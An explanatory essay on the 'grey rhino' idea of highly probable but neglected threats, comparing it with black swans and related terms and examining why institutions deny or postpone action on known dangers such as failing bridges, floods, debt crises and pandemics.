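# Grey rhinos: foreseen but neglected threats, and whether AI catastrophe is one

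## What a grey rhino is

A grey rhino is a visible, highly probable and high-impact threat that is neglected by the people able to act on it. Michele Wucker, an American policy analyst and former financial journalist, introduced the term at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2013 and published a book about it, *The Gray Rhino*, in 2016. Her examples include bankers who stayed in subprime loans despite warnings, and foremen who kept a factory running with cracks in its walls until it collapsed. The term is partly an answer to the black swan, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's name for an extreme event that lies outside an observer's expectations. Wucker thinks people too readily use that name as an excuse after disasters they could have seen coming.

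The phrase has since spread well beyond finance. China's official press took it up in 2017, and Wucker has applied it to artificial intelligence. Whether a danger counts as a grey rhino depends on what the words in the definition mean, and Wucker has changed her wording over the years.

### Where the idea came from

Wucker began with two debt crises. In March 2001 she visited Buenos Aires and found shops closed, foreign debt rising and dollars leaving the country. Argentina had pegged its peso to the dollar, so it could not easily devalue its way out. Her preface, reprinted in part in WTTW's *New Book ‘The Gray Rhino’ Puts Emphasis on Recognizing Looming Threats* (2016), describes a proposal from academics and Wall Street figures that creditors write off 30 per cent of the debt to avoid a larger and more chaotic loss. After she reported it, several bankers rang her to say that the write-off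 was necessary but that they would lose their jobs if they said so in public. Nine months later the currency collapsed, and the banks lost roughly 70 per cent.

Ten years later, Greece's figures looked much like Argentina's. In *Move Over, Black Swan*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, Wucker (2016) recalls writing a paper in 2011 that held up Argentina as a warning to Greece. This time traders and bankers discussed the problem openly, and early in 2012, at the last minute, private creditors agreed to a large restructuring. The comparison led her to ask why some people who see a problem coming act on it while others don't (Kalb, 2016, *Q&A with Michele Wucker*).

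The two cases are a good reason to ask that question, but weaker evidence for an answer. Besides its bankers' candour, Greece differed from Argentina in that its collapse might have brought down the euro, which gave many people a reason to prevent it. The 2012 deal also didn't end the crisis. In the same talk, Wucker described a fresh panic over Greece in the summer of 2015 and said she went back and forth on whether panic or slow bargaining had served the country better.

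Wucker wanted a more active image for such threats than the elephant in the room. The elephant stands still, and everyone assumes that nobody will do anything about it. In *Top Ten Ways to Add Gray Rhinos to Our Vocabulary*, she asks for a word that "doesn't take for granted that we will ignore an obvious threat". A charging rhino forces a decision, since standing still is also a choice. In the safari scene of her first chapter, standing still is the one thing the guide has told the tourists never to do. Wucker also wanted the image to honour people who face such threats and hold to account those who let themselves get trampled.

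Wucker came to the colour by chance. She told Jaye (2017), in *Do “Gray Rhinos” Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, that a friend had joked she could call her idea a black rhino. When she looked it up, she learned that black and white rhinos are both grey. This suited her purpose well, because their names draw attention away from the most obvious fact about them.

### The four conditions

In her first chapter, Wucker defines a grey rhino as "a highly probable, high-impact threat: something we ought to see coming". This covers probability, impact and visibility, but not neglect. Her publisher includes neglect, calling a grey rhino a "highly probable, high impact yet neglected threat". The definition needs it, because otherwise every large danger that people handle competently would count.

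Other versions of the definition differ on whether a grey rhino must be a threat. Wucker describes the subject of the 2013 Davos address as "highly probable, high impact crises". A later version of her website has "danger or opportunity", and in a 2017 interview with the Carnegie Council she called grey rhinos "value-neutral". Kodak, one of her favourite cases, shows why she included opportunities. It invented the digital camera but held it back for fear of hurting its existing business, so its real mistake was to pass up an opportunity. But a firm whose market is about to vanish also faces a threat in the ordinary sense, so the narrower wording already covers Kodak, and adding "opportunity" mostly blurs the definition.

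The rhino is the threat, not the disaster that may follow. In Argentina the rhino was a debt that the country could not go on servicing, and the disaster was the default. Wucker does not always keep the two apart (the Davos wording has "crises", and the publisher's examples include the fall of the Soviet Union), but the difference matters because a threat can exist without its disaster, as it did when creditors cut Greece's debt in time. Several threats can also lie behind one disaster. Wucker told Jaye that a "crash" of grey rhinos, the zoologists' word for a group of them, lay behind the financial crisis of 2008, and that their interaction was much harder to predict than any one of them. "Probable" has to mean probable if nobody does more than they are doing now. Otherwise, preventing a disaster would show that there had been no threat.

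Whether a threat is probable also depends on the period considered. In the 2016 talk, Wucker recalled odds of about one in ten over fifty years for a major earthquake in the Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the Pacific coast of the north-western United States. She was quoting loosely from memory, so the figure is useful only as an illustration. If the chance is the same every year, it comes to about 1 per cent over five years, 19 per cent over a century and 65 per cent over five centuries. On these numbers, a major earthquake is much more likely during the life of a hospital designed to last a hundred years than during a mayor's four-year term. In a post written soon after the book came out, Wucker similarly wrote that the very largest Cascadia earthquake is most likely a black swan "in our lifetime" but probably a grey rhino later on, while the smaller ones are grey rhinos already.

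Her other test, that a grey rhino is a matter of "when, not if", is too broad, because anything with a steady chance above zero happens eventually. That includes a large asteroid strike, yet when readers asked whether the asteroid Apophis was a grey rhino, she replied that NASA scientists rate the risk as extremely low. It would be more useful to judge a threat's probability over the period that a decision covers, such as the life of a building or the term of a loan. She also hasn't said how probable a threat must be to count. Asked about odds, she cited the market strategist Byron Wien, who defines a surprise as something that he thinks is at least 50 per cent likely and the market does not, and admitted that the line around "probable" was "a little bit strange".

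The definition doesn't specify who a threat must hurt for its impact to count as high. Wucker applies the term at every scale, from a friend's failing marriage to climate change, so "high" has to mean high for some particular person or group. One of her tests of importance, which she gave the Carnegie Council, is whether a threat would stay isolated or set off others, as a property crash does when it spreads to the rest of the economy. After the 2016 talk, Barry Herman of The New School told her that other people might look at what worries her and see a squirrel, because their concerns are different. Slow growth in the world economy, for instance, may not bother those who are comfortable with existing policy. Wucker granted that different people have different grey rhinos, and added that a threat to many people, if left alone for long enough, reaches the richest as well. That is sometimes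 true, but when it isn't, the people in charge may see the threat clearly and be indifferent to it because they have no reason of their own to act.

How visible a threat is depends on who is looking. The book's first chapter opens with Glenn Labhart, who in the autumn of 2001 was chief risk officer of Dynegy, an energy company that was planning to buy the energy trader Enron. He could not work out how Enron calculated the profits and cash flow of its trading business, and he warned the board that the numbers did not seem to add up. Dynegy went ahead, but with a clause that gave it Enron's most profitable pipeline as security, and it withdrew on 28 November as Enron's share price approached zero. Labhart had training and access that an ordinary shareholder lacked. Even so, he saw only that the accounts made no sense, not that Enron would go bankrupt, and the story rests on his own recollection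 nearly fifteen years later.

On Wucker's first night on safari, a German family pointed out twenty elephants on a far hillside, but she could not see any of them. She concluded that spotting even very large animals takes practice, which seems to conflict with the "obvious dangers" of her subtitle. The two are consistent if a danger only has to be visible to those able to act, or to experts they could consult, and not to the public. For example, engineers at General Motors knew that a 57-cent ignition switch was dangerous, but drivers did not.

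Neglect is the hardest condition to pin down, because it compares what people do with what the threat justifies. In the Argentine case, this can be roughly calculated. A creditor who accepts the write-down loses 30 per cent for certain, while one who refuses loses 70 per cent if the country defaults and nothing if it doesn't. Refusing is therefore the worse bet once the probability of default passes 30/70, or about 43 per cent. Traders were already speaking of the default as a question of when, so on these figures the banks as a group were neglecting the threat. (This assumes that the write-down would have worked, which nobody can now check.) But if one bank had given up its 30 per cent alone, Argentina would very likely have defaulted anyway, and that bank would have had to explain the loss to its shareholders. According to WTTW's excerpt, no bank dared to be the first. Refusing was reckless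 for the banks as a group but quite sensible for each of them, so anyone alleging neglect has to say who was neglectful.

Neglect also comes in degrees, and it can end. In 2016 Wucker saw growing action on climate change after the Paris agreement, but had met nobody who thought it was enough. If it had been enough, climate change would, on a strict reading, have stopped being a grey rhino, however large the danger remained. Wucker herself uses the term more loosely and still applies it to dangers that people manage well. A danger can't be neglected if nothing can be done about it, but this excludes fewer cases than one might think. A town that can't stop a tornado can still install a warning system.

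### Charging, recurring, meta and unidentified rhinos

Wucker described four kinds of grey rhino to Jaye. A charging rhino needs an immediate response, starting with the questions of how fast it is coming and how much damage it will do. Argentina's debt in the spring of 2001, nine months before the collapse, is a fair example. A recurring rhino has come before, so people have some idea how to deal with it. Examples are financial crises and influenza, for which forecasters spend months each year working out which strain to prepare against. A meta-rhino is a structural fault that makes other threats harder to handle, such as a company board whose members all went to the same schools and assess risks in the same way. An unidentified rhino is one whose nature is still unclear. Her example was artificial intelligence, where in 2017 the only certainty she saw was a huge disruption of job markets.

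These kinds overlap, since a financial crisis can be both recurring and charging, and they do not all meet the four conditions equally well. Influenza is a doubtful case in any year when health authorities have prepared properly. The meta-rhino looks less like an approaching threat than a reason people neglect other threats. The unidentified rhino meets the visibility condition only if it is enough to see that something large is coming without knowing what it is. Wucker also describes five stages in the response to a grey rhino: denial, muddling, diagnosis, panic and action.

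### A failing bridge

Kirkus Reviews lists the 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis bridge among the book's cases of ignored warnings, and Wucker writes about officials who knew how badly bridges had deteriorated but kept putting off repairs. For a simpler, imaginary example, suppose inspectors tell a city council that a bridge's main girders are corroding and that, if traffic stays the same and no repairs are made, the bridge will more likely than not fail within ten years.

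The likelihood is judged over ten years because the chance of a collapse on any given day is tiny, as any councillor could truthfully say. A collapse would harm whoever was crossing at the time and cut the road to a hospital across the river. The inspectors can see the threat, and so can the councillors once they open the report, but the drivers cannot. Neither the inspectors nor the drivers are neglecting it, so whether it is neglected depends on what the council does next and what it could do. If the council closes one lane to lorries and books the repair for the following spring, it has arguably done what the inspectors recommended, and the bridge is dangerous but not a grey rhino. If it files the report and spends the money on something else three years running, the bridge meets all four conditions, even though it is still standing.

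If the council does pay for new girders, there will be no collapse to prove the inspectors right, and a resident who resents the bill can say that the old girders would have held.

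## How grey rhinos differ from black swans and other surprises

If the corroded bridge fell, the councillors might well call it a black swan. They could honestly do so only if the collapse met Taleb's definition of the term.

### Taleb's black swan

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people make up explanations that make it look predictable. The name refers to the belief Europeans held before they reached Australia that all swans were white, which a single black swan was enough to refute. A black swan needn't be bad, and Taleb's examples include the spread of the Internet as well as the market crash of 1987.

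An event can be very unlikely without lying outside expectations. The odds of a roulette wheel with one zero landing on it five times in a row are about 1 in 69 million, and any casino can calculate them in advance. But nobody can give odds on something they have never thought of. In *Coronavirus* (2020), the economist John Kay therefore puts black swans among the "unknown unknowns", at the opposite extreme from true randomness.

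Taleb's favourite illustration, which he uses in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), is a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days and kill on day 1,001. Each feeding strengthens the statistical case that people care about its welfare. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from a run of identical results, would put the turkey's chance of another good day at 1,001 in 1,002 on the eve of its death, when its confidence is highest. The death surprises the turkey but not the butcher. In a footnote to the second edition of *The Black Swan*, Taleb writes that the most severe mistake in reading him is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for all observers. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

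So one event can be a black swan for some people and the result of a grey rhino for others. A driver who crosses the bridge every morning has no reason to expect a collapse, but the council that filed the inspectors' report does. The turkey's case is not an example, because the turkey can't see the danger and the butcher isn't neglecting one.

A councillor who never opened the report is harder to classify. He did not expect the collapse, just as the turkey did not expect its death, but the warning was on his desk. Taleb defines a black swan as an event outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it. The report did convincingly point to the collapse, so the collapse was not a black swan, even for this councillor. Without the "because" clause, a grey rhino would become a black swan for anyone who did not read the warning. The clause is easy to forget because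 Taleb insists that black swans depend on the observer.

Taleb and Wucker also disagree about whether people act on what they know. Taleb writes that if the risk of the September attacks had been reasonably conceivable the day before, they would not have happened, and that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, there would have been a warning system. "What you know cannot really hurt you," he concludes. But the bankers Wucker describes knew about the danger in Argentina and still lost 70 per cent. Taleb's own prologue gives another reason to doubt his conclusion. He imagines a legislator who, just before the attacks, forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. The measure works, but nobody learns that it did, and the public may well vote him out of office for wasting money. A politician who expected that could know about a danger and leave it alone.

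### Grey swans, dragon kings and elephants

A grey swan is an event that people know is possible but consider unlikely. It differs from a black swan because someone has thought of it, and from a grey rhino because its probability is low. As with the Cascadia earthquake, the probability depends on the period considered, so the same event can be a grey swan for next year's budget and a grey rhino over fifty years if people neglect it.

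Some writers include neglect in the definition of a grey swan, which removes most of the difference from a grey rhino. A 2025 article in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, described grey swans as rare but foreseeable events for which "we don't (or won't) adequately prepare". Its examples include a conflict over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of advanced chips, and a court ruling that makes AI companies pay for the text and images they train on. Such an event is a grey rhino in Wucker's sense if it is more likely than not to happen within the period that matters. Otherwise it isn't, however poorly people have prepared.

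Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, introduced the term "dragon king" in 2009. In many kinds of data, such as city sizes or stock-market losses, larger cases become rarer at a steady rate. Taleb's extremes usually fit this pattern, so nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Sornette argues that a few cases are too big to fit it (Paris is far larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest) and that some special mechanism must have produced them, such as a bubble in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. If so, the mechanism may leave signs before the crash. "Dragon king" describes an event's size and cause, whereas "grey rhino" also describes how people responded to a threat. If regulators ignored convincing signs of such a bubble, both terms would apply.

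Wucker told Jaye that nobody talks about the elephant in the room, whereas people do talk about grey rhinos without acting on them. Her founding case has features of both. Traders in 2001 spoke openly of an Argentine default, which made the default a grey rhino, but the bankers who favoured a write-off would say so only in private, which made the write-off an elephant in the room. An elephant also need not be a threat. It can be any awkward fact that everyone present has noticed, such as a colleague's drinking or a founder's incompetence.

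### Predictable surprises

The closest relative of the grey rhino is the predictable surprise, the subject of a book that the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins published in 2004, twelve years before Wucker's. They apply the term to a problem that meets these conditions:

- at least some people are aware of it;
- it is getting worse over time;
- it is likely to explode into a crisis eventually;
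- the key decision makers don't give it priority, or don't respond fast enough to prevent severe damage.

Such problems tend to need a large investment now that pays off only later, and some people usually stand to lose from the remedy.

This covers nearly everything in Wucker's four conditions, and "eventually" has the same weakness as her "when, not if". The main difference is that it also requires the problem to get worse. The corroding bridge meets that requirement, but an earthquake that is equally likely every year does not, although it can be a grey rhino for whoever is building a hospital on the fault.

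The extra condition is useful because it identifies the cases in which delay is hardest to defend. If a structure has a steady 1 per cent chance of failing each year, putting off the repair for a year adds 1 per cent of the damage to the expected loss, and the owner faces the same choice next year. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and doubles each year, it reaches 64 per cent in the seventh year, so a delay that was tolerable at first soon becomes very dangerous.

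Wucker's definition adds little to Bazerman and Watkins's earlier description of neglected problems. Her main additions are a sequence of responses to such problems, from denial to action, and an interest in the people who do act, such as Greece's creditors in 2012. "Grey rhino" is also a more accurate name than "predictable surprise" in one respect, because the people who neglect the threat need not be surprised when it arrives. The bankers who telephoned her about Argentina, for example, expected the country to default.

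### The financial crisis of 2008

Wucker accepts the idea of black swans more than her reputation suggests. She told Jaye that the "crash" (herd) of grey rhinos before 2008 produced a real black swan once the individual dangers interacted.

The rival account is that the crisis was a freak event. Taleb quotes a financial economist who told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2007 that markets had just seen events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Nobody has 10,000 years of market data, so the figure must have come from a model. Taleb's rule of thumb is that estimating how often something happens takes records about three times as long as the average gap between occurrences, or 30,000 years here. Even one such event should have convinced the economist that the model was probably wrong. If he began 99 per cent sure of it and gave 1 per cent to a rival model in which such shocks come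 once a decade, one shock within a year should have left him about 91 per cent sure of the rival. The events astonished only people who trusted the model, including a friend of Taleb's who had bought subprime loans because "30 years of history" showed the trade to be safe.

Taleb himself rejects the black-swan label for the 2008 banking crisis. On a web page that reprints warnings from *The Black Swan*, he writes that a banking crisis was unavoidable and "NOT A BLACK SWAN", just as a drunk and incompetent pilot will eventually crash the plane. He wrote the warnings between 2003 and 2006. In one, he said that Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, seemed to be sitting on a barrel of dynamite. In another, he described banks merging into a few huge, interrelated institutions, so that "when one fails, they all fall". In *Beware those Black Swans* (2010), he argued that the failure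 of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 had confirmed this second warning.

The warning about interrelated banks fits poorly with Wucker's division, because it concerns the interaction that she considers so hard to predict. At least one author had foreseen in print that trouble at one bank would bring down the others. He gave no date or trigger, and he chose the passages himself after the event, so they don't prove that a central bank should have been convinced, but they do show that the idea was available. In December 2007, when the mortgage market was already in trouble but Lehman was still nine months from failing, Watkins called the subprime crisis a predictable surprise.

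For most bank directors, the 2008 crisis was a black swan only in the loose sense that they didn't expect it. Wucker's broader statement to Jaye, that a group of rhinos stands behind "every supposed black swan", is too strong. After any disaster, people can find somebody who had worried about one of its causes, and hindsight bias will make that worry look like foresight.

### COVID-19

Taleb had better evidence for his foresight about COVID-19, because he put his warning in writing at the time. On 26 January 2020, four days before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, he and two colleagues at the New England Complex Systems Institute published a short note, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020). They argued that early estimates of the virus's spread and death rate were probably too low, because past outbreaks had happened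 in a less connected world, a few "superspreaders" infect far more people than the average suggests, and deaths lag behind cases. They expected contact tracing to be overwhelmed soon, so they recommended cutting travel and contact at once, while little was known about the virus. They also wrote that "outbreaks are inevitable", but criticised officials who believe that nothing can be done.

Two months later, according to The New Yorker, Taleb told Bloomberg Television that it irritated him to hear the pandemic called a black swan. He said that it was predictable, that he had predicted it, and that governments "did not want to spend pennies in January". He prefers to call it a white swan, meaning a high-impact event that is certain to happen eventually. His co-author Yaneer Bar-Yam made the same distinction to The Currency, an Irish business publication.

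An obvious objection is that Taleb himself, in the prologue of *The Black Swan* (2007), listed epidemics among things that "follow these Black Swan dynamics". *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, July 2020) partly answers this. It says that the central misunderstanding of the book concerns events whose general properties are well known but which can't be predicted individually. For the largest pandemics, the chance that deaths exceed some number *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x* raised to the power −α. If α is 1, a pandemic that kills ten times as many people is only ten times as rare. The paper reports that α is below 1 for pandemics, so the toll grows faster than the rarity. The biggest outbreaks then dominate any average, and adding more past cases never makes the average settle down. The true average is finite, since there is a limit to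 how many people can die, but no realistic record is long enough to find it. Taleb and his colleagues could therefore be sure that severe pandemics would come and still have no useful forecast of when the next one would start or how many it would kill.

This answers the objection in part. It explains how people can expect a kind of event and still be shocked by each instance, but it also means that the 2007 list was misleading, because a reader would naturally take "Black Swan dynamics" to mean that epidemics are black swans. The same distinction helps clarify Wucker's term. Well before 2019, some severe pandemic within a few decades was a grey rhino for health ministries, because there were plenty of precedents and preparation was poor. Haldar (2024), in Project Syndicate, calls COVID-19 a "gray rhino" for much the same reason.

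The January note, however, doesn't show that this outbreak was highly likely to become a pandemic, and its argument didn't depend on that. Norman and colleagues wrote that humanity will very probably survive any one such event, but if it keeps taking the risk, its chance of surviving them all falls to zero. With a 99 per cent chance of surviving each event, the chance of surviving a hundred is about 37 per cent, and of surviving five hundred less than 1 per cent. (This assumes that the danger doesn't shrink as people learn from each event. If it shrinks fast enough, the chance of survival levels off above zero.) On this reasoning, even an improbable threat can deserve an immediate response. Wucker's case for acting rests on high probability, so people who believed that the virus would probably die out could have accepted her definition and still done nothing. Taleb's argument would still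 have given them a reason to act. He and his colleagues limit it to risks that spread and multiply, because they admit that some warnings are frivolous.

Even when a pandemic is foreseen, some of its consequences may be a surprise. In *Black Swan Events*, written in late March, the investor and essayist Danco (2020) argued that the pandemic itself wasn't a black swan, since plenty of people had warned of one, but that the collapse of small businesses might be. He thought people had imagined either the medical consequences or the end of the world, and that nobody seemed to have asked what would happen if everyone stayed at home for three months and every small business closed at once. This was only his impression, and he invited readers to correct him. Norman and colleagues had already written that reducing mobility would "cost something", but that is much less specific than predicting a wave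 of restaurant bankruptcies. If Danco was right, the same pandemic could be a grey rhino for a health minister and a black swan for a restaurant owner.

### Black swans in an unchanging world

Both cases suggest that the surprise came more from people's beliefs than from the events themselves. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) express this idea mathematically in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, which aims to help machine-learning systems cope with rare disasters. They argue that researchers wrongly assume such disasters come only from changing environments. A black swan can also arise in a fixed environment, they say, if people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

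Lee and colleagues define black swans using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each action brings a reward and a chance of reaching each next state. They compare the real process with the one a human perceives, in which one function distorts the rewards and another the probabilities. An action in a given state is a black swan if it meets two conditions. First, its true reward must be lower than its perceived reward by more than some large constant. If the constant is 500, a loss of 1,000 that people perceive as a loss of 200 meets this condition. Second, its true probability must be above zero but below some small threshold, while people treat it as impossible.

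In the model, an agent with distorted perception still chooses the best policy if there is only one decision or only two states. With three states and two steps, it can choose a worse one. Lee and colleagues' main theorem is that, as the agent gains experience, its estimates converge on the world as it perceives it, but a gap between that world and the real one can remain however long the agent continues. This resembles the turkey's mistake, since more data gathered in the same way makes the agent more confident without making it right. However, their formula guarantees a gap only if the misjudged losses start at less than half of the largest possible loss.

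Lee and colleagues' examples are weaker than their mathematics. They say Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within 72 hours "without any precursor", and that only investors' perception of it had changed. But Bear Stearns, another investment bank, had needed a rescue six months earlier. A bank that depends on short-term loans can also fail because lenders believe it will, so during a bank run a change in perception is itself a change in the environment. In their insurance example, people pay 15 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, which is more than the expected loss of 10. They are giving a rare disaster too much weight, whereas a black swan requires them to give it none.

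If black swans come from misperception, they may look like grey rhinos that people have failed to notice. This does weaken the contrast, because Lee and colleagues' black swans are mistakes that people could have corrected, which makes them hard to excuse. Taleb had already tied black swans to the limits of people's knowledge, so on this point the paper makes his view more precise. Black swans and grey rhinos still differ in probability, which is easiest to see by comparing how likely a threat is with how likely the people able to act believe it is.

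| | They judge the likelihood about right | They treat it as impossible or negligible |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare threat** | Grey swan | Black swan, as Lee and colleagues define it |
| **Probable threat** | Grey rhino, if they still do too little | Grey rhino, in the stage of denial |

The boundary between the rows again depends on the period considered. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps running will eventually meet one of its black swans, so if the people operating a long-lived system keep treating the danger as impossible, it is also a grey rhino.

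### Whether the black swan has become an excuse

Michele Wucker thinks talk of black swans has done real damage. In a 2020 *Washington Post* op-ed, quoted at length on her website, she blames an "obsession" with the metaphor for a sense of helplessness and says it gave policymakers cover for failing to act on climate change, health care and the pandemic. People clearly do use the term as an excuse after a disaster, and she told Jaye that in 2007 it provided "a very convenient explanation" of the financial crisis. It is much harder to show that the term made people less likely to act beforehand. That would take something like a comparison between organisations that had adopted the idea and similar ones that hadn't, which Wucker doesn't offer. Governments were neglecting obvious dangers long before 2007. Wucker also has a reason to make the metaphor look harmful, because she is promoting a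 rival one.

Taleb agrees with her that the term is misused. He told The New Yorker that he hadn't meant to supply "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". The misuse is widespread. Lee and colleagues, for example, list the COVID pandemic as a black swan, four years after Taleb publicly denied that it was one. He is partly to blame, because he also said that "just about everything of significance around you might qualify".

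But Taleb's book does not excuse people who fail to prepare for black swans. Since black swans can't be predicted, he advises building systems that survive them. His model is the human body, which has two kidneys and two lungs, a redundancy that an economist would consider inefficient. He wrote in 2010 that there would have been no crisis if the banks had kept high cash reserves. So even a director who honestly did not foresee the crisis would still have to explain why his bank was so fragile. Robustness also costs money, because spare cash earns little in years when nothing goes wrong, and shareholders notice the low returns. Wucker's approach can be much cheaper when somebody has already identified the danger, since a council that knows which girders are corroding can replace them and leave its other bridges alone.

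## Denial and muddling: why a known danger is left alone

A council that has been told which girders are corroding may still not replace them. The cause may be denial or muddling, the first two stages in Wucker's sequence. In denial, people refuse to accept that a threat exists or how large it is. In muddling, they admit the threat but put off an adequate response. The difference matters because better evidence may persuade a council that doubts its inspectors, but not one that already believes them and won't spend the money.

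### Telling denial from muddling

Wucker modelled her stages on the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief. In her World Economic Forum article *How can we overcome the most likely risks of 2016?*, she writes that denial lets people absorb a shock gradually but also delays their response. In the next stage, muddling, people see the problem but "find reasons not to deal with it promptly". Both definitions depend on what people think, which outsiders can't observe, and members of an institution rarely all think the same thing.

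Her cartoon characters make it harder to tell denial from muddling. She told the Carnegie Council that the personalities in her online quiz grew out of the five stages. The rhino flattens the "pancake" because he never saw it coming. But he can't have rejected a threat he never saw, so he is ignorant rather than in denial. The "ostrich" knows there is a problem and sticks his head in the sand, which she calls muddling, though most people would call it denial.

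An institution is easier to classify if we compare the loss implied by the best available evidence, the loss it admits in its own documents, and its spending on prevention. It is in denial if its documents omit the loss or put it far below what the evidence implies. It is muddling if its documents put the loss about right but it spends far too little to match. For example, a council that calls serious corrosion cosmetic in its minutes is in denial, while one that accepts the inspectors' report every year but keeps deferring the repair is muddling.

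| | Denial | Muddling |
|---|---|---|
| **People who give warnings** | The institution disputes or ignores them | It thanks them and commissions another study |
| **Plans** | They assume that the event won't happen | They exist in draft, with deadlines that keep moving |
| **Money** | None, since officially there is nothing to prevent | Some, but much less than the admitted loss would justify |

Silence is the hardest response to classify as denial or muddling. According to the CFA Institute's *Is Your Gray Rhino Plan in Place?* (2017), Wucker told a conference of financial analysts that a US bank regulator had ignored 700 whistleblower complaints about Wells Fargo's sales tactics. This looks like denial from outside, but the officials may have believed every complaint and found it awkward to act, and only their internal records could settle that. Commissioning a study can be ambiguous too,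 because a council needs some investigation before it spends a lot of money on a bridge, but a fourth study that repeats the third is muddling.

People can also admit a fault but deny how much it will hurt them. Wucker thinks people at every level of General Motors, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo knew that something was badly wrong but misjudged both their chances of getting into trouble and the total cost. By the test above, this is denial, because the loss they admitted was too small.

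### Why people reject a warning

In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School trace poor preparation for disasters to six biases. A summary of the book, Wharton's *Ostrich Paradox* (2023), lists them as myopia, amnesia, optimism, inertia, simplification and herding. Three of these best explain denial. Optimism is the tendency to underestimate how likely a loss is, and Meyer told Wharton Magazine that it is the most fundamental of the six. Myopia is the tendency to look too short a time ahead when weighing the cost of protection against its benefits. Herding is the tendency to copy others, including people with the same biases.

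Suppose a town has a 2 per cent chance of a flood each year. A flood would cost it 1,000 units, and a levee that would prevent floods for fifty years costs 150. The chance of at least one flood is 2 per cent over one year, 8 per cent over four years and 64 per cent over fifty. Someone who looks only a year ahead can correctly say that a flood probably won't happen, so myopia can lead to denial even when everyone has the facts right.

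Optimism alone would have to be extreme to make the levee look like a waste of money. Over fifty years the levee is worth building if the yearly chance of a flood is above 0.3 per cent, so people would have to underestimate the true chance of 2 per cent almost sevenfold to reject it. A smaller underestimate is enough if people also look only a short way ahead. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and looks ten years ahead expects the levee to save 100, less than it costs. He would build it if he corrected either error, because he would expect it to save 200 at 2 per cent over ten years, or 500 at 1 per cent over fifty.

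Herding makes such errors hard to correct. A householder who sees that none of her nine neighbours has flood insurance may think that nine people have judged it unnecessary, when eight of them copied the ninth. Conformity can also silence people who aren't in denial, such as the Argentine bankers who backed a write-off only in private. An outsider could easily have thought that such bankers saw no danger.

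These biases probably explain an uninsured householder better than they explain a government that employs flood engineers. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short accept that the biases exist but doubt that they have a strong or consistent effect on what people want from public policy. They cite research by Gattig and Hendrickx, who found that people discount uncertain future consequences when thinking about their own finances, but much less or not at all when thinking about environmental policy. At least one of the six biases will also fit almost any failure in hindsight, so showing that a particular bias was at work requires some record of what people believed beforehand.

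### Why people admit a danger and wait

Muddling can happen without bias. In *Wucker, Michele*, a review of Wucker's book for Investing by the Books, Mats Larsson reads her as treating denial as mainly psychological and muddling as mainly social and institutional. One reason he gives for muddling is that the cost of acting comes out of this year's budget, while the cost of waiting comes later.

In the levee example, the expected loss from flooding is 2 per cent of 1,000, or 20 a year. Over fifty years that adds up to 1,000, nearly seven times the price of the levee, or about 430 if the town discounts future savings at 4 per cent a year. Over one four-year term it is only 80. The levee takes seven and a half years to pay for itself, so a mayor who counts only the costs and savings of her own term will leave it to her successor, who has the same reason to wait. She also has a 92 per cent chance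 of leaving office without a flood, so she will probably never have cause to regret waiting. But if every mayor waits, the town is more likely than not to flood within fifty years.

Free riding, in which people leave others to pay for something that benefits them all, can stop even a patient mayor from building a levee. If ten towns along the river each expected to lose 100 over fifty years, and a single levee costing 150 would protect them all, they should clearly build it together. No town would build it alone, because it would spend 150 to save 100. If they split the bill, each would pay 15 and come out 85 ahead, but each would do better still if the other nine paid. The banks that held Argentina's debt were in much the same position.

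If there are only two towns and each stands to lose 500, either would gain by building the levee alone. Both may still wait, hoping the other will pay. So free riding can delay even a job that one party could do alone.

National disaster relief also gives towns less reason to protect themselves. In the three years before the 2004 presidential election, the US federal government paid out 59 cents in relief for every dollar of disaster damage, up from 11 cents before the 1988 election, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* by Healy and Malhotra (2009). A town that could count on the 2004 rate would expect to lose only about 8 a year of its own money, and the levee would take 18 years to pay for itself.

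### What voters reward

A short term need not stop a mayor from building the levee if voters reward her before they see any benefit from it. Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters reward presidents for this kind of preparation. They matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every US county with disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood-control works and planning for earthquakes. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for the national swing at each election, so that counties that always flood, or always vote Republican, would not distort the result.

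Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending did not. An increase in relief from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party. From the effect of a 1 per cent rise in total relief, they estimated that each extra vote cost about 27,000 dollars. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its difference from the effect of relief was statistically significant.

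Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of the preparedness that voters were failing to reward. A dollar spent on it seemed to prevent about 7 dollars of damage within one four-year election cycle and about 15 dollars in total, after they discounted later savings and allowed for wear on levees and equipment. Their standard error implies a wide range for the single cycle, from about 1.60 to 13 dollars, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The estimates are also averages, and Healy and Malhotra admit that the next project would probably do less good than the most urgent ones already built. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about 3 billion dollars a year on relief, roughly 16 times the 195 million it spent on preparedness.

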